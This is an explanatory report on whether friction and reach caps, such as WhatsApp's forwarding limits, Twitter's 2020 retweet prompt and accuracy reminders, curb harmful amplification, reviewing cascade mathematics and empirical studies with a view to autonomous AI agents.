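# Would friction and reach caps on autonomous AI agents curb harmful amplification?

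## What do friction and reach caps limit, and how could they stop something from spreading?

Friction slows down what a user can pass on through a messaging app, social network or other online system, and a reach cap limits it. Platforms adopted these measures against rumours, spam and abuse, with human users in mind. Some AI systems can now post, send messages and fill in forms on their own, and the same measures are an obvious way to try to limit them. How well they would work depends on which part of the spreading process each measure acts on.

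### The vocabulary

*Amplification* is any process that carries content or an action to many more people or systems than its originator reached directly, as when neighbours keep passing on a photo of a lost dog until it reaches a whole town. Amplification is harmful when what spreads does damage, such as a false claim, a fraud, a campaign of harassment or a flood of automated submissions to a public office. An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. For example, an assistant asked to find a plumber might pick ten firms, write to all of them and book one. An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it runs.

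*Friction* is a design feature that makes an action take more time or effort without forbidding it, like the "are you sure?" box that appears before a computer deletes a file. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) gives as examples a delay before a post goes live and a question that tests whether the user has understood what a click will do. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, to include designs that reduce an action's impact, such as limits that a user cannot get past. The wider definition suits a broad survey, but it blurs the difference between a prompt that a user can click through and a limit that they cannot, which matters a good deal for agents.

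There are two kinds of cap. A *rate limit* restricts how many actions an account or agent may take in a given time. Garland and colleagues mention the dating site Coffee Meets Bagel, which limits how many connection requests each user can make a day. A *reach cap* restricts how many people, chats or systems one message, account or agent may reach, such as the maximum size of a group chat.

*Fan-out* is the number of recipients or chats one sender passes an item to in one step, so a person who forwards a recipe to four family chats has a fan-out of four. When recipients pass the item on in turn, they create a *cascade*, a branching chain of reshares that starts from one post. In the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, for example, people filmed themselves being doused with iced water and nominated friends to do the same, which produced more than 17 million videos on Facebook.

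A *virality circuit breaker* is a rule that slows an item down once it is spreading unusually fast, often until someone has reviewed it. It is modeled on stock exchanges, which halt trading for some minutes after prices fall steeply. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Center for American Progress proposed in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* that platforms stop recommending fast-growing posts about the virus until someone had reviewed them, while still letting users share them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* sets the trigger at exponential growth, as the counterpart to free fall in the stock market.

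### The reproduction number

Students of cascades borrow their main quantity from epidemiology. The *reproduction number* is the average number of new sharers that each sharer creates. Above one a cascade tends to grow, and below one it dies out. For messages that people forward between chats, it is a product of three things:

reproduction number = chats per forward × readers per chat × chance that a reader forwards

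In *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks*, Iribarren and Moro (2007) measured these terms directly in marketing campaigns in eleven European countries. Newsletter subscribers could recommend the newsletter to friends by email, and the message reached 31,183 people. Only 8.79% of recipients passed it on, and those who did wrote to 2.96 others on average. Multiplying the two gives about 0.26 new recipients per recipient (each email has one reader, so the middle term drops out). A number that low should keep cascades small. The theory predicted an average of 4.39 people per cascade, and the campaigns produced 4.34.

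Suppose every chat has 50 readers and each reader has a 2% chance of forwarding a message. Each chat then produces an average of 50 × 0.02 = 1 new sharer, so a sender who forwards to 20 chats creates 20 new sharers. A cap of five chats would reduce that to 5, and a cap of one chat would reduce it to 1.

These figures compound. In *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024), the expected number of shares up to step T is n₀(1 + R + R² + … + Rᵀ), where R is the reproduction number and n₀ the number of original sources. The formula is an approximation for the first few rounds of a cascade. From one original sharer it gives the following:

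| Chats per forward | Reproduction number | New sharers in round 2 | New sharers in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a reproduction number of exactly one, the average number of new sharers stays level from round to round, but chance eventually ends the chain. Getting clearly below one in this example also requires changing something other than fan-out. If the chance of forwarding also fell to 1%, the reproduction number would be 0.5, and the whole cascade would average 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 sharers, including the original.

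The example assumes that no two audiences overlap and that nobody loses interest over time. Neither is true in practice. Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011), in *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, followed 3,553 stories on Digg, where users voted for news links and saw their friends' votes. About 63% of the users who saw a story through a friend had more than one friend voting for it, and the repeat exposures hardly raised the chance of a vote, so each new voter brought fewer new readers than the last. After about a hundred votes, the chance that a new reader would vote also began to fall. In this way, the average number of new sharers each sharer produces can start above one and fall below it. Most of the stories reached fewer than 0.1% of active users. The review *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (2016) reports the same general pattern across social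 media and links it to the shortcuts people use to decide what deserves their attention.

A reproduction number of 20 is only an illustration. In *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook and found values close to 1.8. If that figure is a fair guide, halving fan-out, with all else unchanged, would have lowered the reproduction number to about 0.9 even for these cascades.

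"Changing nothing else" is a large assumption, though. The same study found that cascades with small audiences at each step compensated with a higher rate of uptake. A sender limited to five chats will probably pick the five most likely to respond, which raises the chance of forwarding even as the cap lowers the fan-out. Averages also hide the effect of a few unusually active senders. In the email campaigns, about 2% of senders wrote to more than ten people, and Iribarren and Moro attribute most of the transmission to such extraordinary events. A cap of five would have limited these senders without affecting the typical sender, who wrote to three people.

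### Slower, smaller, less harmful

When people say that a limit "works", they may mean that an item spread more slowly, reached fewer people in the end, or did less damage. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Epidemiologists distinguish suppression from mitigation. In *Behavioral Fatigue*, suppression means pushing the reproduction number below one, so that the number of infected people falls, while mitigation means lowering it to a value still above one, so that the number rises more slowly. Cutting the fan-out from twenty chats to five is mitigation. The invented cascade adds 160,000 new sharers in its fourth round without the cap, but takes until its eighth round to pass that figure when the cap is in place. If a round takes a day, the cap delays reaching that figure by about four days.

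A cap that leaves a message's reproduction number, R, well above one mainly delays its spread. Suppose audiences overlap at random in a large but finite population, and each person decides only once, on first reading, whether to forward the message. If the message takes off, the share z of the population that eventually reads it satisfies a standard equation from epidemic theory, z = 1 − e^(−Rz). Cutting R from 20 to 5 lowers that share only from nearly 100% to 99.3%. The effect is larger when R is closer to one, and cutting it from 2 to 1.5 lowers the share from about 80% to 58%. When R is one or below, the share is negligible. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) applies a curve with the same threshold to misinformation.

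In larger models too, interventions slowed spread but did little to stop it. In *The effect of multiple interventions to balance healthcare demand*, simulated mitigation of covid-19 in the United Kingdom postponed the peak but did little to reduce the total number infected. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated forwarding limits, which made highly viral content spread up to ten times more slowly but did not stop it.

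Delay can still help if someone acts during it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts about misleading claims in the 2020 US election. In its simulations, removing everything on a topic after 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8%, and doing so after four hours cut them by 55.6%. If a cap slows the cascade, less of it will have happened by the time of a four-hour review, which is the reasoning behind a circuit breaker.

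Delay alone may also contain a cascade. If interest fades over time regardless of how far the cascade has spread, a slower one gets through fewer rounds of sharing before people tire of it. It is hard to say how often this happens. In the Facebook data from Cheng and colleagues, people who joined a simple reshare cascade did so after 22.5 seconds on average, while those who joined a nomination cascade, such as the Ice Bucket Challenge, took about twelve hours. Yet the nomination cascades averaged some 6 million participants, against 1 million for the reshares. The data included only five nomination cascades, picked because they had grown large, and friends' expectations pushed people to take part. These cases show that a slow cascade can become very large, but they are little evidence of how often that happens.

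Limiting sharing does not necessarily target harmful posts. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, simulated a network in which friction blocked some reshares at random. The number of posts fell, but their average quality did not change. Quality rose only when a prompt also taught the simulated users to tell good posts from bad. The unchanged quality follows almost directly from the model's design, because the friction affected good and bad posts alike, but a real cap that ignores content does the same.

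One way a content-blind cap could raise the share of accurate messages is by limiting how much they change as people relay them. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) cites a tweet about a "street style shooting" for an advertisement in London, which within minutes had become a warning of gunfire. In the paper's model, capping the number of times a message can be relayed, or failing that the number of people each sender can forward to, raises the proportion of messages that come from near the source and are still accurate. The argument applies to errors introduced during relaying, not to lies invented at the source.

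Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they do not know how much reducing the volume of misinformation would reduce harm. For some abuses, volume and harm are much more closely linked. If an agent sends 10,000 fraudulent messages, nobody needs to forward them, so the reproduction number is irrelevant. A rate limit of 100 messages a day would limit the agent to 100 targets that day.

### Ceilings and prompts

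The reproduction number is a product, so halving either the number of chats or the chance of forwarding halves it. Small reductions in people's willingness to share can also add up to a larger overall reduction. In the Twitter simulations, a nudge that made people 10% less likely to share cut total engagement by 26.4%.

A cap on chats, group size or messages per day holds whatever the sender thinks of it, while a prompt can reduce forwarding only by affecting the sender's thoughts or feelings, through second thoughts, embarrassment or irritation. Garland and colleagues call measures like prompts cognitive or normative friction, and distinguish them from structural friction, which changes how the system itself carries content. They judge structural friction more dependable at scale, although two of their three main examples of it are models.

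A cap of five chats per forward does not stop anyone from forwarding the same message again to five more. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and rely on the repetition being "much more burdensome". In the invented example, a sender who forwards the message four times is back at twenty chats and a reproduction number of 20. The cap therefore works partly because most people won't bother to repeat the forward. A ceiling on the total number of chats a message or an account may reach does not have this gap.

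Human senders also add a lot of friction that nobody designed. The people in the email campaigns took a day and a half on average to pass the message on, and one took 69 days. They got bored, ignored repeats and wrote to three friends when they could have written to fifty. Every reproduction number measured on people already reflects this friction. The question for AI agents is which of these effects, designed or accidental, would remain if the sender were software.

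## Did WhatsApp's forwarding limits slow misinformation?

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app with more than two billion users, has tightened its cap on forwarding several times since 2018. The company cannot read the messages, so the cap applies equally to family photos and dangerous rumours. The limits almost certainly reduced forwarding. Their effect on false messages is much less certain, because the main evidence is the company's own counts and a simulation.

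### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp originally let users forward a message to 256 chats at once. In July 2018, WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test of lower limits, which were 20 chats for users generally (Fortune, 2018) and five in India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else. Rumours about child abductors were circulating in India at the time, and mobs had killed people they suspected because of the rumours. BuzzFeed News reported that more than a dozen people were killed that year after WhatsApp hoaxes. On the day of the announcement, the Indian government warned that it might sue WhatsApp. The company's post didn't mention the killings and presented the change as a way to keep the app private and intimate.

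WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to all users in January 2019. On 7 April 2020, it announced a stricter limit for "highly forwarded" messages, those that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Users could forward these to only one chat at a time. Hoaxes about the coronavirus pandemic had been spreading on the app, including one that blamed 5G phone networks for the outbreak, according to MacRumors (2020).

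A further limit came in 2022. After a trial in test versions of the app, which WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* documented, WhatsApp restricted any message that someone had already forwarded once to one group at a time. Meanwhile the groups were growing. The maximum size was still 256 members in 2019. It reached 1,024 in November 2022, according to Meta's *Sharing Our Vision for Communities on WhatsApp* (2022), and 1,500 in November 2026, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026). Multiplying the number of chats by the largest group size gives the most people that one forward could reach:

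| Date | Messages covered | Chats per forward | Largest group | Maximum reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | All | 256 | 256 | 65,536 |
| July 2018 | All | 20 (India 5) | 256 | 5,120 (India 1,280) |
| January 2019 | All | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| April 2020 | Highly forwarded | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| November 2022 | Forwarded at least once | 1 group | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| November 2026 | Forwarded at least once | 1 group | 1,500 | 1,500 |

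A message that nobody has forwarded yet can still go to five groups, which now means up to 7,500 people, more than the 20-chat limit allowed in 2018. But few groups are near the maximum size. The typical group in the Indian and Indonesian samples described below had about 35 members, so the higher limit on group size mostly helps people who run very large groups.

### What WhatsApp's figures count

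WhatsApp has published two figures on the effect of its limits. In its April 2020 post, the company reported that total forwards had fallen by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. Later that month, about two weeks after the one-chat rule began, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). In 2024 it gave the figures as "over 25%" and "over 70%" in answers to Mozilla, a non-profit that had petitioned it to add a pause before forwarding during elections.

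Both figures count true and false messages together. To find out what highly forwarded messages contain, researchers have to ask users for them. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024), Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues collected 1,391 such messages from 180 volunteers and had local experts check them. Misinformation made up about 26% of the messages in India, 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia. The samples were small and unrepresentative (the Indian volunteers were 31 men from one village), but they show that false claims were still being forwarded many times in 2023 and 2024, with all the limits in force.

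If the false share in India was also 26% before the one-chat rule, 260 of every 1,000 highly forwarded messages would have been false. A 70% fall would leave 300 messages, which could in principle include all 260 false ones. That is very unlikely, but the published figure does not rule it out, and it is no reason to assume that true and false messages fell equally.

Part of the drop in forwards also follows directly from the rule. Someone who used to pick four chats and can now pick only one sends 75% fewer forwards. If that person pastes the text into new messages to the other three chats, the number of forwards still falls, but the number of readers stays the same.

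WhatsApp introduced the one-chat rule after what it called a significant increase in forwarding during the first weeks of the pandemic, so some of the 70% fall may have been a return to normal. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how much of the fall the rule caused.

Mozilla asked WhatsApp which of its measures worked best against disinformation and how it measured that. The company replied that looking at the measures in isolation would miss their full effect, and gave the same two figures. Mozilla objected that outsiders could not judge the limits without knowing what the company counted as success.

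### A simulation on real political groups

For their simulation, de Freitas Melo and colleagues joined public WhatsApp groups about politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia and saved what people posted from about 60 days before each country's election to about 15 days after. The Indian data were by far the largest, with 5,839 groups and 362,739 users, against 414 groups in Brazil and 217 in Indonesia. The researchers followed images, because people usually pass these on unaltered, and used a digital fingerprint to recognise copies.

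They then linked any two groups that shared a member and simulated a message spreading through the largest connected part of the resulting network. They used a *susceptible-exposed-infected* model from epidemiology, in which a susceptible user has not seen the message, an exposed user has received it in a group, and an infected user has shared it. The simulation begins with one randomly chosen infected user, who posts the message to a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed, and each exposed user has some chance of becoming infected and posting it to other groups. This repeats in rounds until the message stops spreading or everyone has shared it. They ran the simulation with limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups.

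The lower limits slowed the message but did not stop it, and it could still reach the whole network within about 60 rounds. The paper's estimates of the delay are inconsistent. According to the results section, limits can slow the spread about tenfold at every level of virality tested, but the conclusion puts the delay at up to about a hundredfold for limits as low as five, compared with the original 256. The tenfold figure seems safer because it appears alongside the experiments.

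The finding that limits delayed the message deserves more weight than the finding that they did not stop it. In the basic model, users never lose interest, so anyone exposed to a message can always share it later. In a connected network, the message will then almost certainly reach everyone eventually, whatever the limit.

A limit of five groups can restrain only users who belong to more than five of the groups in the data. Most users belonged to few, while some in India belonged to more than 300, so the simulated delay presumably comes from restricting a small number of very well-connected people. If those people run political campaigns, they also have the most reason to look for a way around the limit.

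All of this evidence concerns public groups, but most conversation on WhatsApp is private. De Freitas Melo and colleagues argue that public political groups are central to misinformation campaigns, and that members then share the content in private chats. Their simulation does not cover the spread into private chats.

### When a delay is enough

De Freitas Melo and colleagues studied images that appeared in at least two WhatsApp groups and found that 80% of them made their last appearance within two days of their first. A message that spreads slowly enough may therefore stop circulating before it reaches many people.

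Suppose a picture would reach everyone in 12 hours with no limit, and people lose interest in it after two days. If a limit slowed it tenfold, it would need five days, so people would lose interest after 40% of that time. It would probably have reached far fewer than 40% of users by then, because cascades start small. If a limit slowed it a hundredfold, it would need 50 days and would barely have begun to spread when people lost interest.

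The researchers added a maximum message lifetime to their model. With forwarding limited to five groups, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all of them. After about 50 rounds, many users had seen the message but not yet shared it. The researchers suggest disabling forwarding for the message at that point, if someone has identified it as false by then.

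They also converted rounds into minutes, using the gaps between real posts of the same image. With the limit set at five in every country, the results differed greatly. In one version of the model, 60% of Indian users had seen the message within 200 minutes. In another, about half of Brazilian users had shared it after two days. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80% of users. A message that circulated for only two days would therefore complete most of its spread in India and about half in Brazil, but would fail to reach most people in Indonesia. The effect of the same cap can thus vary greatly between networks.

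The limits partly shaped the measured lifetimes, because forwarding was already capped at five chats in India and Indonesia and at 20 in Brazil during the study. Slower spread might also keep some messages circulating for longer. Interest in an election rumour fades after the vote, but a false cure for a disease is just as new to someone who first sees it a month later.

The minority of images that circulate for a long time are a bigger problem for the argument. In Brazil and India, about 20% of shares came more than a week after an image first appeared, and some images were still circulating after two months. False content may be especially common among these long-lived images. Garimella and colleagues found that people often shared misinformation again after fact-checkers had debunked it. In 2013, a viral video that supposedly showed the killing of two young men in Muzaffarnagar, India,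 helped set off riots in which dozens of people died. The police later found that the video was more than two years old and came from another country. Slowing its spread by a few days might have given the authorities time to respond, but people could still have shared it afterwards.

A targeted limit makes more sense for old hoaxes. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposes labelling images that fact-checkers have already found false and restricting their forwarding. This does nothing about new rumours, and it depends on fact-checkers outside the company.

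### Ways around the limit

Besides repeating a forward, users can save a picture or video to their phone and send it as new. Fact-checkers in Brazil already saw people doing this in 2018 to remove the "forwarded" label, according to Poynter (2018). The re-sent file also has no forwarding history, so it escapes the stricter rule for highly forwarded messages.

Other features of the app allow wide distribution without forwarding. When de Freitas Melo and colleagues wrote in 2019, users could forward a message to only five chats but could send one to a broadcast list of up to 256 contacts. In 2022 WhatsApp added Communities, which join up to 50 groups and give administrators an announcement channel that members of all the groups can see. David Nemer, who studies misinformation in Brazil, told BuzzFeed News that one post there could reach far more people than a message forwarded to one group,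 and asked what purpose the forwarding limits then served.

These workarounds take effort, which an organised campaign can divide among many people. In 2018 Amit Shah, a leading figure in India's ruling party, claimed that the party had 3.2 million people in its WhatsApp groups. At 256 members each, that would be at least 12,500 groups, and reaching them five at a time would take at least 2,500 forwards. At one forward every ten seconds, this would take one person about seven hours, or a hundred volunteers about four minutes.

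Software can do the same without volunteers. De Freitas Melo and colleagues found that more than half of the repeat posts of an image in India came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with about 20% in Brazil and Indonesia. They checked manually for the reason and found more automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups. They collected these data after the five-chat limit took effect, so the limit did not prevent rapid automated posting, although the data cannot show how much more there would have been without it. Tedium is the main deterrent to a person repeating a forward, but a program can keep going unless something else limits its total activity.

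WhatsApp does use other tools against automation. It told Mozilla that it bans more than 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. In October 2025 it began testing a monthly cap on messages that get no reply, described in Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients*. Every message to someone who has not answered counts towards the cap, and a reply removes that person's messages from the count. Sending in small batches does not get around this cap, because the count builds up over the month. That makes it a better model for limiting software than the forwarding cap, though WhatsApp has published no results from the test.

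### Shorter chains and clearer messages

A forwarding cap could also help people learn from the messages that still reach them. Jackson and colleagues study a claim that passes from person to person and can take two forms, such as "the vaccine is safe" or "the vaccine is unsafe." At each step, someone may drop the claim or reverse it, by mistake or on purpose.

Suppose that at each step "unsafe" turns into "safe" with probability *a*, and "safe" into "unsafe" with probability *b*. After *t* steps, a claim is more likely to arrive as "safe" if the vaccine really is safe than if it is not, and the difference in probability is (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ. If *a* and *b* are both 11%, the difference is 78 percentage points after one step but only about 8 after ten.

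A reader who hears from enough separate chains could still detect an 8-point difference, but only by knowing the error rates quite precisely. Suppose the vaccine is unsafe, and at each step claims flip to "safe" 12% of the time and to "unsafe" 10% of the time. After ten steps, half the messages will read "safe". The same is true if the vaccine is safe and the two rates are swapped, so a reader who does not know which rates apply cannot tell from the messages whether the vaccine is safe.

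Messages from nearby sources are much more informative, and a cap on forwards raises their share. Suppose everyone hears from 20 people, each of whom hears from 20 others, and so on for three steps. Then 20 of the 8,420 possible messages, or 0.2%, come from one step away. If everyone hears from five people instead, the share is 5 out of 155, or 3.2%. A cap on sending has this effect because users must, on average, hear from as many people as they send to.

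Jackson and colleagues prefer a limit on the number of steps a message can travel when a platform can track them. WhatsApp tracks this for forwarded messages, and its April 2020 rule, which tightens the cap after five forwards, comes close to their recommendation. Neither kind of cap makes messages more accurate when a campaign sends a lie directly to thousands of groups.

### The missing test

No published study appears to isolate the effect of any of WhatsApp's limits on false content. The first test was a good opportunity for such a study because, for six months from July 2018, users in India could forward a message to only five chats while users elsewhere could forward to 20. Researchers could have compared the trend in India with the trend in other countries if they had counts of false messages from before and after the change. Encryption makes such counts hard to get, and Garimella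 and colleagues collected their donated messages only after all the limits were in place.

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest experiment, which tested a different kind of friction on more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned some users to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, video and audio for three weeks, and asked them not to open such files manually. The researchers' summary, CSMaP's *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation*, reports that exposure to false rumours fell by 0.38 of a standard deviation. Exposure to true news fell by less. On average, participants became no better at recognising false stories, although those who normally received political content several times a day improved and those who rarely received any got worse.

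Less contact with political groups may even leave some people less informed. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, randomly invited people in Tamil Nadu, India, to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Joining made them better at telling true news from false, but also moved them towards the party that ran the group.

Both experiments concern what voters know and believe, not the violence that prompted the first limit. A rumour about child abductors can lead to a killing within hours, so slowing it could give the police or a local official time to step in, even if most people's beliefs don't change. Nobody has measured how often that happened.

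## Do prompts before resharing reduce false news, or only sharing?

Unlike WhatsApp's caps, a prompt before resharing leaves the decision to the sender. A prompt that makes people think about accuracy should reduce shares of false stories more than shares of true ones, while one that is simply a nuisance should reduce both by about the same amount.

Twitter's 2020 change to its retweet button reduced news sharing in general, but sharing from unreliable outlets fell no more than sharing from other outlets. Reminders about accuracy reduced the sharing of false posts in particular. The effect was large in a survey experiment but only about 2% to 6% on real platforms.

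### Twitter's retweet button

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter added a step to retweeting. When people pressed the retweet button, the app opened a box prompting them to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Anyone who left the box empty could still send an ordinary retweet. Twitter hoped that people would "consider why they are amplifying a Tweet", according to Fox Business' *Twitter enacts multiple changes around retweets and tweet recommendations*.

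Twitter (2020) reported that, with the prompt in place, retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, and the combined total fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of the total. For every 100 shares before the change, there were about 22 fewer retweets and fewer than two extra quote tweets afterwards. Of the extra quote tweets, 45% consisted of a single word. Twitter restored the old button on 16 December because the prompt did not seem to have added context.

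The company also said that the change had slowed misleading information "by virtue of an overall reduction in the amount of sharing". As with WhatsApp's counts of forwards, this was inferred from total volume. Ershov and Morales (2024) tested it more directly in *Sharing News Left and Right*. They collected over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and compared how often people retweeted them before and after the change. They also used third-party ratings of each outlet's factual reliability and political slant to see which kinds of outlet lost the most retweets.

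Retweets of news outlets fell by more than 15% on average. The fall was no larger for outlets with low factual ratings, and if anything it was smaller. It varied much more by political leaning, from about 20% for liberal outlets to 5% for conservative ones.

The average fall in retweets is hard to attribute to the button alone. Twitter changed the button for everyone at once, which left no comparison group, and made other changes in the same weeks, such as no longer recommending tweets that a user's contacts had liked. The comparison between outlets is stronger evidence, because anything that reduced retweets generally would have affected reliable and unreliable outlets alike.

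Ershov and Morales found that differences in the presence of bots did not explain the political gap. Bots could have produced it because they retweet without pressing a button on a screen, so outlets with many bots among their sharers would have lost fewer retweets. They also could not explain the gap by other characteristics of the outlets, the outlets' criticism of big technology companies, or the tone and predicted virality of their tweets.

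Data on individual users pointed to the simpler explanation that conservatives changed their behaviour less than liberals did. Similarly, tweets by college football teams in mostly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than tweets by teams in mostly Democratic ones. Football tweets have no obvious political slant, which suggests that the difference lay in the audience. This audience difference could also explain the smaller fall among unreliable outlets, if more of their readers were conservative.

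The ratings apply to whole outlets, and even an unreliable outlet publishes true stories. The comparison could therefore miss a difference if users dropped an outlet's false stories more often than its true ones.

Twitter was also asking people to read articles before sharing them. According to the technology site Input, this prompt appeared when users were about to quote a tweet that linked to an article. News outlets' tweets usually include such links, so the prompt may account for part of the fall that Ershov and Morales measured. Neither their comparison nor Twitter's totals separate the effects of the two prompts.

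Reading an article before sharing it can help when the headline misrepresents the story, but it helps less when the story itself is false. Any extra reading also seems to have been modest. Visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites fell after the change, so any readers the prompt added were too few to replace those lost when retweets fell.

### An experiment with true and false tweets

Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, chose the posts they studied, so they could compare true ones with false ones. During the 2022 US midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two false and two true. One false tweet said that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms, and the other said that President Biden was adding more tax agents than the country had detectives. The true tweets were about applications for student debt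 relief and bathrooms in Florida schools.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups and asked them to share one of the tweets or none. In the group that saw no prompt, 28.0% chose a false tweet and 29.7% a true one. The table gives the change from those levels in percentage points, and the last column shows the fraction of chosen tweets that were false.

| What participants saw before deciding | False sharing | True sharing | False tweets among those chosen |
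|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 28.0% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Notice that sharing would take an extra click | −3.6 | No change | 45% |
| Warning that a lot of false news circulates | −11.5 | +8.1 | 30% |
| Offer of fact-checks of the two false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 | 40% |
| Request to rate each tweet's accuracy and slant | −14.1 | No clear change | About 32% |

The evidence that a meaningless extra click deters people from sharing false tweets in particular is weak. Sharing of false tweets fell by 3.6 points, with no apparent fall for true ones. But with nearly 800 people in each of the two groups, the margin of error on the difference is a little over four points either way, so the fall could be due to chance.

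The experiment probably also understates how much an extra click reduces sharing overall. The researchers recorded people's choices after telling them about the extra click but before they had to make that click, so anyone who gave up at the confirmation screen still counted as sharing. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that each additional click substantially reduced sharing.

The warning did best because it reduced false sharing and increased true sharing. Part of the increase in true sharing may come from the rule that each person could share only one tweet. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth (Guriev, Henry, Marquis, and Zhuravskaya)*, a set of comments on the experiment, Lemoli suggests that the warning may have led people to switch from a false tweet to a true one. On a real feed, people can share as many posts as they like, so someone who decides not to share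 a false story need not share a true one instead.

Most participants also never posted anything. In the group without a prompt, 57.7% chose a tweet to share, but only 11.3% completed the steps to post it on their own account. The results therefore mainly show what people were willing to share in a survey. The participants came from a paid survey panel, and Lemoli notes that they were more educated and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. If liberals respond more to prompts, as Ershov and Morales found, the effects might be smaller among users in general.

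### Beliefs, reputation and effort

Guriev and colleagues also considered three channels through which the prompts might work. A prompt might change what people believe about a tweet (*updating*), make them care more about their reputation for sharing accurate news (*salience*), or make sharing more trouble than it is worth (*cost*).

To separate these, they modelled the decision in two steps, which tweet to share and whether to share at all. In simplified form, a tweet's appeal to a given person is:

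appeal = a + b × perceived truth + c × political agreement + d × (perceived truth × political agreement)

The constant *a* covers everything else about the tweet, such as how sensational it is. Perceived truth matters because some of the audience will know when a tweet is false and will think less of whoever shared it. Political agreement matters because people like to persuade others and show which side they are on. The last term allows true stories that suit one's own side to be especially attractive, perhaps because they are more persuasive.

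Updating changes how true a tweet seems, or which side it seems to favour. Salience changes the weights, mainly by raising *b*. Cost lowers the chance that the person shares any of the tweets, but doesn't change their ranking.

To measure beliefs, the researchers asked participants how likely each tweet was to be true and paid them for accurate answers. Without a prompt, people rated false tweets 39% likely to be true on average and true tweets 78%, yet they shared both about equally often. The warning lowered the average for false tweets by 5.3 percentage points and the offer of fact-checks lowered it by 6.2, although nearly three-quarters of those offered fact-checks opened at least one. The extra click had no effect on beliefs.

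Guriev and colleagues then simulated each prompt with only one channel switched on. Updating alone barely changed sharing, even when the prompt was a fact-check, and its contribution was about a tenth the size of the other two. Salience reduced sharing of false news and increased sharing of true news under every prompt, most strongly under the warning. Cost reduced sharing of both true and false news.

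The added effort accounts for the poor result of fact-checking. With the appeal of the tweets held constant, offering fact-checks reduced the chance that people shared anything by 19.8 percentage points, and asking them to rate the tweets reduced it by 14.7. The figure for both the warning and the extra click was 2.6, too small to distinguish from zero. Fact-checks made people choose somewhat more carefully, but they also tired people out, and people shared fewer true tweets as well. Lemoli suggests that a similar loss of engagement could explain why Twitter dropped its read-first prompt.

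Beliefs still matter to sharing, even though updating played a small role. Perceived truth strongly predicted which tweet people picked, but the prompts did not change those perceptions much. People who already suspect that a story is false may need a reason to act on that suspicion more than they need new information.

The evidence for salience is less direct. The researchers inferred it from the greater weight people put on accuracy after a prompt. In their model, that weight comes from concern for reputation, but people who remembered that accuracy mattered, or who wanted to look careful in front of the researchers, would have made the same choices. In each case, the prompt depends on people caring about accuracy or about others' opinions. Whether AI agents have any equivalent is a separate question.

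The reputation account also implies that the audience matters. In another simulation, Guriev and colleagues raised from 4% to 6% the share of people who know for certain which news is true. Sharing of false news fell by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing of true news rose by 13.1. Most of the effect came from senders expecting a better-informed audience, which would be harder to persuade and quicker to judge them. This is a model prediction that nobody has tested by training people.

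### Accuracy reminders on Facebook and Twitter

Ads can remind people about accuracy without adding a step to sharing, so they can test the effect of a reminder with almost no friction. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports two large tests.

Meta's researchers ran the Facebook experiment in early 2023, with about 33 million US users. They randomly chose some users to see accuracy reminders in place of ordinary ads, an average of 3.2 times over three weeks. One reminder was a nine-second video that encouraged viewers to check for accuracy. Another gave the statistic that 88% of Americans think it's important for the news they read online to be accurate.

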